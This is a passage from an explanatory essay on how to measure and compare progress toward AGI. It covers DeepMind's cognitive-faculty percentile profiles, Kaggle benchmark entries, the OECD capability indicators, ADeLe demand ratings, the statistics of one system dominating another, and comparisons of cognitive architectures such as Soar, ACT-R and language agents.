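| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills from experience or teaching |
| Memory | Keeping information over time and retrieving it |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
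| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and changing approach |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular fields |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding well |

Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should target specific abilities, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that the answers don't appear in any system's training data. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty.

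A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties should do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. The paper doesn't name a percentile at which a system becomes AGI, and its example profiles describe hypothetical systems.

Percentiles make scores on different abilities easier to compare. A mark of 60% may be excellent on one test and poor on another, but the 60th percentile always means doing better than 60% of the people sampled. However, the same rise in percentile can reflect a small or a large gain in ability. If human scores follow a bell curve, moving from the 89th percentile to the 99th takes a gain in score more than four times as large as moving from the 50th to the 60th. Percentiles also can't separate two systems that both beat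 everyone in the sample, even if one is far better than the other.

### What the framework leaves open

The framework measures what a system accomplishes, regardless of how. Burnell and colleagues want it to work for any design and doubt that the brain's mechanisms are a good guide to machines. They therefore test how well a system keeps track of information over time, rather than short-term and long-term memory as such. A model that writes itself notes could pass the same test as one that stores memories in its weights.

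Tools make it harder to measure abilities separately. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose a system's parts, and the parts may not be separable. But if a system can search the internet, a test of historical facts measures its ability to search rather than its memory. The paper lets testers decide how to handle this for each test, but asks that they at least give people in the baseline the same tools.

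The disputes about harnesses therefore apply to profiles too. *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (Kang and Aaron, 2026) describes a benchmark that Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, published with one AI company. A rival company objected to its model's result, reran the benchmark with its own method of condensing long conversations, and got a substantially better score.

Testers must also decide how to combine many tasks into one score for each faculty. The paper mentions simple aggregation and item response theory but doesn't choose between them, so averaging can still hide a weakness within a faculty. Memory, for example, covers both general knowledge and the ability to remember particular events. Suppose a typical adult scores 50 on each, and a model scores 95 on knowledge and 10 on events. The model averages 52.5, which puts it above the typical adult on memory even though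 it is much worse at remembering events.

### Filling the gaps in the tests

Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps elsewhere. DeepMind and Kaggle therefore ran a competition for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. According to the launch post by Burnell and colleagues, the competition offered $200,000 in total, with two prizes of $10,000 for each ability and four grand prizes of $25,000.

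The results came out on 1 June. NoCode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also repeats complaints from users of the forum Hacker News that AI had written another winning entry. If true, this would embarrass the judges, but it wouldn't show that the entry's test was bad. Kang, who manages Kaggle's benchmarks, said during the competition that getting expert judges to agree was part of the work.

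*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, its author's winning entry in the executive functions track. Turn Bench has eight variants of simple turn-based games. In the farming games, a player can gather resources now or build a farm that will produce them later, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, and kept building after calling this a critical mistake.

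That looks like a clear failure to change approach, but Turn Bench is still far from what the framework requires. Only five people tried the battle games, the harder of its two sets. All five found them easy, but that is too few people to give a percentile. The winner also concedes that there is no reason to assume in advance that success in such games carries over to real work.

Other entries produced scores that need the same kind of baseline. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry on metacognition, gave seven models 100 questions each, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.58. Turning that score into a percentile would require giving the same questions to a representative sample of people.

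### Levels of ability and levels of demand

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, rates AI using levels defined by written descriptions instead of percentiles. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, cover nine abilities: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition with critical thinking, knowledge with learning and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. The last three concern seeing and acting in the physical world. Each ability has five levels that lead up to full human equivalence.

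According to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, the OECD released the indicators as a beta version for comment. Levels defined by written descriptions are easy for policymakers to understand and can cover abilities that nobody has tested properly. But the OECD acknowledges that adequate benchmarks for the advanced levels are often lacking, so placing a system at those levels depends heavily on expert judgement.

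A percentile or a level does not directly predict whether a system can do a particular new task. Zhou and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with ADeLe, a framework that rates how much of each ability a test question demands. Experts write a rubric describing every level of each ability, and a language model uses the rubrics to rate large numbers of existing benchmark questions. A tester can then estimate a system's ability from the level of demand at which it starts to fail.

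*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, an August 2026 study that builds on this method, compares it to the high jump. If an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three. We can predict much less from knowing that she cleared 85% of her jumps, because we don't know how high the bar was. A language model can rate tests for language models without circularity because it only applies rules that people wrote.

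The researchers started with 18 abilities. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated how much each of 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks required each ability, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two abilities because the models' ratings for them barely agreed. One was attention and inhibitory control, and the other was prospective memory (remembering to do something later). They merged the remaining 16 into eight dimensions because questions that required one ability often required others too.

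For each dimension, the researchers subtracted a question's demand D from a system's ability c. Most questions have several demands, so they combined these margins with a rule that gives extra weight to the smallest, then used an S-shaped curve to convert the result into a probability of success. They chose how much extra weight to give by simulating 20 systems with known profiles and checking how well the method recovered them. The correlations between true and estimated abilities ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. The simulated systems were built to satisfy the method's assumptions, so this result shows only that the method works if those assumptions are right.

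The study profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. These are the average estimates:

| Dimension | Mean for the six systems |
|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 4.08 |
| Language | 4.02 |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory (events) | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 0.29 |

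Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.70 across the eight dimensions and Gemini 3 Flash 3.38, while the other four systems averaged between about 2.6 and 2.9. The profiles had similar shapes, but the gaps between systems varied by dimension. On action planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37.

The researchers don't assume that level 4 on one ability is as demanding as level 4 on another. If the object permanence rubric had rated every relevant question one level higher, every system would have scored about one point higher on that dimension, and the gaps between systems would have stayed the same. The study is therefore better evidence that the six systems share a pattern than that they are worse with objects than with people.

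### How often one system dominates another

The simplest way to rank profiles without a total score is to check whether one system dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good at everything. For example, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes a competition entry in which models had to schedule employees' shifts, a planning problem that came in three sizes.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
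|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

Gemini dominates the other three models, but none of those three dominates another. Gemma is the best of the three on small problems, GPT-5.4 on medium ones and Claude on large ones. Claude is well behind on average, yet it would be a better choice than GPT-5.4 for large schedules. So dominance can fail even within one kind of planning task, which is a small part of one faculty.

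Dominance can become very rare as the number of abilities grows. If two systems' scores on k abilities are independent and never tie, each system has a (1/2)^k chance of scoring higher on all of them. Since they can't both do so, the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^k, or 2^(1 − k). For ten abilities that is 1 in 512, so almost every pair would go unranked.

But language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. To see the effect, suppose each score is the sum of a general level, which a system carries into every ability, and a part specific to that ability. A large difference in general level will usually outweigh all ten specific differences, so the better system wins everywhere. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of abilities has the same correlation, these are the chances for ten abilities:

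| Correlation between abilities | Chance that one system dominates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.73 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 61% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the formula is 2/(k + 1). The chance still falls as testers add abilities, but far more slowly than when abilities are independent.

These figures are for pairs of systems chosen at random. If two systems have the same general level, they differ only in the specific parts, and the chance of dominance goes back to 1 in 512 however strong the correlation is. Dominance can often rank this year's best model above one from three years ago, but it will rarely rank one of the two best current models above the other.

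Measurement error makes dominance harder to detect. If one system is truly better on all ten abilities, and each test has an independent 90% chance of ranking the two correctly, all ten tests will be right only 35% of the time. In the workplace study, Gemini 3 Flash scored 5.06 on integrating and controlling information, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.90. The typical uncertainty on that dimension was about 0.38, so the 0.16 gap is weak evidence that Pro doesn't dominate Flash. Reducing this uncertainty can take many trials. Aaron, a Kaggle engineer, reports that one comparison of models at poker took about 400,000 hands to reach statistical significance.

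Coarser scales make dominance more common because they create ties. If two systems were equally likely to be at any of five levels on each of nine independent abilities, one would dominate the other about 2% of the time, compared with 0.4% if ties were impossible. A scale like the OECD's can therefore rank more pairs of systems, but only by ignoring differences within a level.

### Thresholds and named uses

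Under a threshold rule, a system qualifies if it reaches a minimum on every ability. One system can therefore qualify and another fail even when each is better than the other at some abilities. The natural threshold in DeepMind's framework is the human median on all ten faculties, and Burnell and colleagues write that a system above it matches at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. Only 1 adult in 1,024 would be if the faculties were independent, and only 1 in 11 if every pair correlated at 0.5. Most adults would fail the test, which matters if AGI means being as capable as a typical person rather than an unusually well-rounded one.

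The threshold also needs a standard of reliability. DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, launched in November 2026, has 544 simple questions in 136 groups of four similar items. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When credit required solving every item in a group consistently, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. All five would pass a 95% threshold under the first scoring method but fail it under the second.

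Someone with a particular use in mind can set thresholds based on what the job requires. The invented system X scored 80 on reasoning, 70 on memory and 60 on vision, while the invented system Z scored 90, 30 and 70. Tutoring a pupil for a year might require at least 60 on both reasoning and memory, so only X qualifies. Checking single photographs for faults might require at least 70 on reasoning and 65 on vision, so only Z qualifies. A buyer could use these results to choose a system for either job, but they don't show which system is closer to AGI.

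The workplace study asked 410 workers what their jobs need. Each worker chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out procedures received the most points for nearly every activity. The six systems were strong on facts and language, but most were much weaker at planning.

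The researchers used these points as weights in a geometric mean to give each system a single suitability score for each activity. They warn that the weights measure how important an ability is, not what level of it the activity requires. A surgeon might give hand control 30 points out of 100, but a system with excellent medical knowledge and unsteady hands would still be unfit to operate. The score can suggest which systems to try, but an employer would then have to test them on the job.

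### Disputes over the list of abilities

DeepMind's list comes from research on people. Burnell and colleagues expect that some human faculties won't matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings by laser. A human list is reasonable when the goal is to match people, but it is less suitable for comparing different kinds of system because it may omit what a specialist system does best. A language model might outscore a Go program on all ten faculties, but if an eleventh score for playing Go were added, neither system would rank above the other. When no scores are tied, adding a dimension can remove the ranking between two systems but can't create one where there was none.

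Lists made for similar purposes also differ. The AGI Score counts speed as one of its ten abilities, while DeepMind's framework measures speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. A system that was slower than its rival but better at everything else would dominate under DeepMind's list but not under the AGI Score's. The *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025) lists ten indicators, while the main report lists nine. The main report leaves out consciousness, and few people would agree on how to score a language model for it.

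How a list divides abilities can matter as much as which abilities it includes. DeepMind groups writing, speech, computer control and bodily movement under generation, whereas the OECD has separate scales for language, manipulation and robotic intelligence. Suppose a language model writes better than a robot, but the robot moves better. Neither dominates the other if writing and movement have separate scores. A single score for generation could let the language model's writing make up for its lack of a body, so that it dominates the robot overall.

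Splitting abilities more finely reveals such trade-offs, but each extra score has its own measurement error, and some add little information. For example, the subject scores in MMLU-Pro mostly reflect one general level of ability. A sensible rule would be to split an ability only when systems reliably rank differently on its parts.

The practical objection to profiles is that people will average them anyway. Even the scheduling entry, which was meant to show where each model's planning fails, sorts its leaderboard by the average. The OECD has since turned its nine indicators into an index of the gap between current AI and the needs of each occupation. This index has a clearer meaning than an overall distance to AGI because it concerns a particular job and people who do that job can challenge it.

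Readers average scores by eye even when the total is left out, so the problem remains. The workplace study draws its profiles as radar charts, with one spoke for each ability and a line joining the scores. A larger shape looks like a better system, but its area also depends on the order of the spokes. Scores of 90, 90, 10 and 10 on four spokes enclose an area of 5,000, while the same scores in the order 90, 10, 90 and 10 enclose 1,800. A plain table or bar chart avoids this distortion. If a publisher expects readers to want a total, it can show how the order of the systems changes under several reasonable sets of weights.

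## Comparing architectures by what their designs provide

A capability profile shows what a system can do today, but not how the system does it or what it would need in order to do more. Researchers can study those questions by comparing the components of each architecture, how they work together and how the system learns. Many of the methods come from people who build cognitive architectures, which are designs for a complete mind that uses the same memories and processes for every task.

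### Four families of design

In his 2014 survey, Goertzel sorted designs for AGI into four families.

- Symbolic designs work with explicit facts and rules. One example is Soar, which researchers have been developing for more than 30 years.
- Emergentist designs start from many simple units, such as artificial neurons, and rely on intelligence to emerge from them. The Blue Brain project, which simulated brain tissue, is an example.
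- Hybrid designs combine the two, as Goertzel's own CogPrime does.
- Universalist designs start from an ideal program with unlimited computing power, such as AIXI, and look for a practical version.

The boundaries between these families are loose. People often list ACT-R, another long-running architecture, as symbolic, but *From Language to Action* (2026) calls it a hybrid. According to *Competing Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Soar began as an attempt to build a mind on a single principle and later came to use several. A language model seems to belong to the emergentist family because it is a neural network, but an agent that combines a model with a database and hand-written control software looks more like a hybrid. A design's family indicates how its developers hope to reach AGI, but not how much progress they have made.

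### The Newell Test

Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI who helped create Soar, complained that psychologists were studying the mind in pieces. He listed what any complete theory of the mind should explain. In 2003 the psychologist John Anderson and his colleague Christian Lebiere condensed his list into 12 criteria, which they called the Newell Test. They applied it to ACT-R, which they had built, and to classical connectionism, the style of neural network that became popular in the 1980s.

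ACT-R stores facts and if-then rules. Each fact has an activation level that rises with frequent or recent use, and ACT-R retrieves facts with higher activation faster. Each rule has a utility, estimated from how often it has led to the goal and how long that took. At each step, ACT-R finds the rules that fit the situation and usually applies the one with the highest utility. A classical connectionist network has no explicit rules and learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simple units.

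| Criterion | What the theory should explain | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Learning almost any task | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Acting as fast as people do | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Acting in ways that serve one's needs | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | Coping as knowledge grows | Worse | Mixed |
| Dynamic behaviour | Handling errors and surprises | Mixed | Better |
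| Knowledge integration | Inference, analogy and metaphor | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Understanding and using language | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Self-awareness and its uses | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Acquiring facts, memories and skills | Better | Better |
| Development | How abilities grow in childhood | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | How the mind could have evolved | Worst | Worst |
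| Brain | How the brain carries it all out | Best | Worse |

The grades in the table show where each theory needs work, but they cannot rank the two theories, because they compare each theory only with itself. ACT-R has the higher grade on five criteria and connectionism on three, but that doesn't make ACT-R the better theory. Anderson and Lebiere gave each theory one "best", four "betters", two "mixeds", four "worses" and one "worst", so a theory that lost to its rival on every criterion would still have received the same set of grades. They had first given ACT-R ordinary letter grades. They changed the scheme when reviewers persuaded them to include connectionism, because they didn't think they should grade their own theory against somebody else's.

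### What the commentators objected to

The journal published the proposal with replies from other researchers. Francisco Calvo Garzón argued that classical connectionism was a straw man, and that newer kinds of network would do better on four of the criteria, including knowledge integration. Paul Verschure wanted to add a criterion that a system should acquire its knowledge through its own experience. He thought both theories failed it, ACT-R because its programmers supply much of its knowledge in advance. He also graded his own robot-control architecture on Newell's criteria and gave it three "bests" and no "worst". Anderson and Lebiere declined to dispute his grades, but agreed that ACT-R needs more specified in advance than connectionist models do, and called this its greatest weakness compared with them.

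Richard Young objected that a working program may show only that the programmer was clever, because ACT-R is so flexible that a determined programmer can make it do almost anything. He proposed crediting the architecture when the added program mostly relies on the architecture's own tendencies, and the programmer when the program has to force the result. The same problem arose with the handmade harness that helped Claude Opus 4.6 on a familiar game.

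*Poppering the Newell Test* (2004) objects that the test rewards theories for covering many areas instead of penalising false predictions. Anderson and Lebiere replied that accurate predictions might deserve half the weight in a final test. That weighting would suit a theory of the human mind better than a comparison of routes to AGI. ACT-R cannot remember a long list of digits read out at one per second, which its creators count as a success because people can't either, but which would be a defect in an AGI. The criteria on evolution and the brain also have little bearing on whether a machine can do what people do.

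### A landscape instead of a line of milestones

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to create a map that would suit every kind of design. It grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. They listed 14 areas of competence:

- perception, actuation (movement and tool use), memory, attention and learning
- reasoning, planning, quantitative skills and creation
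- communication, social interaction, emotion, motivation and modelling oneself and others

They then described scenarios in which a system would need many of these at once. The scenarios include the four practical tests that Goertzel and Wigmore also named, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house and learning an arbitrary video game, as well as attending preschool and studying in a secondary school class. The final goal is a test proposed by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, which requires a system to be able to learn any of the thousands of jobs that people do for pay.

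The map has two axes, both from theories of child development. One follows Jean Piaget's stages, from the senses and movement in infancy to abstract reasoning in adolescence. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's ideas about social learning, from turning speech into silent thought, through doing things with a little help, to using a culture's tools, such as books and calculators. Some scenarios cover a large part of the map, such as video games, which range from Pong to three-dimensional adventures.

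Adams and colleagues deliberately left the competencies unordered. Researchers in developmental robotics usually begin with perception and movement and add language later, while those who work with formal logic often do the reverse. A single line of milestones would make one group look advanced and the other look as if it had barely started, only because they began with different competencies. Language models have since reached research mathematics, at the far end of Piaget's scale, while robots were still learning to fold towels. A ranking based on the order of childhood development might therefore place a model that had proved a famous conjecture below a robot that could reliably pick up a cup.

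This fairness means that two systems in different parts of the landscape cannot be ranked against each other. Adams and colleagues do offer a rough guide. A system that did well on tasks covering a quarter of the areas, in several scenarios, would show interesting progress. At half the areas, the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% the system would be close to the goal. They add that this does not rigorously measure the percentage of progress. A system that was competent in 13 of the 14 areas would pass the 90% mark even if the missing area was learning, much as a system without memory can score 90% on the AGI Score.

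They also worried that a bundle of specialised programs could pass, which they called the "big switch statement" approach. To guard against this, they use broad families of tasks in unspecified surroundings, such as any preschool instead of a particular one. Many of the tasks also require learning, so even specialised programs would have to learn.

Adams and colleagues adapted 12 requirements from John Laird and Robert Wray for comparing the designs themselves. One is that nobody should have to reprogram the system for a new task. Others include large bodies of diverse knowledge, knowledge about one's own thinking, and learning continuously from experience. Laird and Wray warned that it may be impossible to extend a design that meets some of the requirements to meet the rest without losing the ones it already meets. A design that meets five requirements could therefore be extendable to all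 12 even if one that meets eight is not.

### When the same label covers different mechanisms

A survey of 40 years of cognitive architectures by Iuliia Kotseruba and John Tsotsos catalogues the designs and their capabilities but predates today's language agents, which use a language model to choose actions. Researchers have since described these agents in terms drawn from cognitive architectures. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes an agent by its memories, its repeated decision cycle and its actions, which can be internal, such as retrieving a memory, or external, such as operating a website. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) matches an agent's parts with those of the Common Model of Cognition, a general outline of a human-like mind. The agent's memory corresponds to long-term memory, its tools to perception and movement, its planning to choosing goals, and its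 control flow to the cycle of applying rules.

These descriptions allow an agent and ACT-R to be put in the same table, but they can also make the two look more alike than they are. Fan and Lan (2026) point out in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* that "memory" in an agent may mean a saved state, a log of events, a searchable store, the text the model is currently reading or a library of programs. A searchable store and ACT-R's memory both supply past information, but in ACT-R past use determines what it retrieves and how long retrieval takes. A searchable store need not work that way.

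The difference is clearest when systems get stuck. Suppose a robot run by Soar reaches two corridors and has no rule for choosing between them.

1. Soar classifies the problem as a tie between two options.
2. It sets up a separate subproblem, which is to decide between the corridors.
3. It solves the subproblem, perhaps by working out that the left corridor leads to a locked door, and returns the answer to the main task.
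4. It turns the relevant conditions and the answer into a new rule, so next time it chooses at once. Soar's developers call this step chunking.

A language agent might try the left corridor, fail, and write itself a note to go right. A checklist could credit both this agent and Soar with "learns from failure". But the agent has to find its note and follow it, while a rule Soar has learned applies whenever its conditions hold.

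Fan and Lan examined how deeply modern agents implement the characteristic mechanism of each of ten older architectures. At level 0, the agent shares only an idea with the older architecture. At level 3, the mechanism controls what the agent does, and at level 4, experience also changes how the mechanism controls it. For nine of the ten architectures, they found a modern agent at level 3 or 4. One person assigned the levels provisionally, so another might assign them differently.

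Each level also describes the best example in the review, and the examples come from many different systems. For Soar's way of getting unstuck, the examples are PALADIN, which classifies errors and looks up a remedy; Shepherd, which lets an agent go back and try another branch; and Reflexion, which changes later behaviour after a failure. No system in the review combined all of Soar's steps. Language agents as a group therefore look more complete than any one of them is, just as a company's models do when someone combines their best scores.

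### Three architectures compared

The table compares a typical language agent with Soar and AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The entries for Soar draw on Fan and Lan's review and on *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026), which lists Soar's memories and ways of learning.

| | Language agent | AlphaZero | Soar |
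|---|---|---|---|
| Learning after deployment | Can save notes and skills, but the model itself usually stays the same | None once training ends | Forms new rules and learns from rewards |
| Memory | Text in view, plus any outside stores | Trained network and current game | Separate memories for the current problem, facts, events and rules |
| Range of tasks | Wide, from written instructions | One game for each trained version | Wide, if someone supplies the knowledge |
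| Data needed | Vast collections of text | The rules and millions of games against itself | Little training data, but much hand-built knowledge |
| Planning | Writes a plan, sometimes with help from a search program | Searches through possible moves | Chooses one step at a time and sets up subproblems when stuck |

The table shows what each system needs to take on a new task, but not how much better one entry is than another, because no row has a common scale. The language agent may need only a paragraph of instructions, AlphaZero needs a set of rules and new training, and Soar needs someone to write down the relevant knowledge. *From Language to Action* makes a similar contrast for robots, noting that the older architectures are hard to adapt to different machines because they need engineered knowledge and many dedicated components.

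The language agent is well ahead of Soar on Laird and Wray's requirement that new tasks shouldn't need reprogramming. Soar has the stronger design for their requirement of continuous learning, because learning is part of its normal operation, so neither system dominates the other. AlphaZero does worse than both on these two requirements, although it plans within a game far better than most language agents could.

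### What a list of components can miss

A checklist that gives one point each for learning after deployment, memory of past events and planning would give Soar and a language agent with a good system of notes the same full score. Yet the agent can draft a contract, debug a program and explain a poem without a programmer preparing it for any of these tasks. The checklist misses this because it records whether a component exists, not how well it works or how much it can handle. For example, ACT-R had a memory for facts in 2003, and its creators had mathematical reasons to think it would cope with a vast number of them, but nobody had built a model with anything close to a person's knowledge. The largest attempt, a dictionary-like database of more than 400,000 items, had not yet been analyzed.

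Whoever writes the criteria can also favour a design without meaning to. Newell's original sixth criterion was the use of symbols and abstractions, which he thought a mind needed to bring distant pieces of knowledge together. Classical connectionists rejected such symbols, so their models would have failed by definition. Anderson and Lebiere noticed the bias and changed the criterion to the ability to combine knowledge, which symbols were supposed to provide. Laird and Wray's list still requires a system to "realize a symbol system". Soar, which Laird helped create, meets this requirement easily, but people could dispute whether a language model does.

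Some designs have also worked without parts that experts thought essential. Many linguists believed that children need a rule to form the past tense, because children say things like "goed", which they have never heard from adults. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a small network that made the same kind of mistake. It was a poor model of how children learn, but it showed that a system could generalise in this way without explicit rules.

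In 2003 Anderson and Lebiere graded connectionism "worse" on vast knowledge and wrote that connectionist models were hardly ready to take the SAT, an American university entrance test. Language models are also neural networks, and factual knowledge is now among their greatest strengths. A grade given to a family of designs can therefore become outdated even if its basic approach survives. Anderson and Lebiere also expected that meeting Newell's criteria would push connectionists towards something more like ACT-R. Developers have since added memory stores and control loops to language models, which fits that expectation, although Fan and Lan find that many of the similarities arose independently.

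In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson suggest listing a feature only if there is a reason any intelligent system would need it. Evidence that people have the feature isn't enough, because some features of the human mind may be accidents of history. By this standard, the list should include the ability to use past experience, because a system without it will keep repeating its mistakes. It shouldn't require ACT-R's particular way of forgetting unless someone can show that other ways of managing a large memory don't work as well.

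Experiments can help settle such questions. Fan and Lan treat each missing combination as a hypothesis to test against the closest existing system, rather than assuming that old mechanisms would improve modern agents. To test Soar's way of getting unstuck, researchers could give two agents the same model and tools, add the full four-step process to one, and set both a series of problems in which some obstacles recur. If the modified agent got past the repeated obstacles faster, without applying its new rules where they didn't fit, the mechanism would be worth having. If the two did equally well, the unmodified agent was probably already doing the job another way, and its missing component would be a poor reason to rank it further from AGI.
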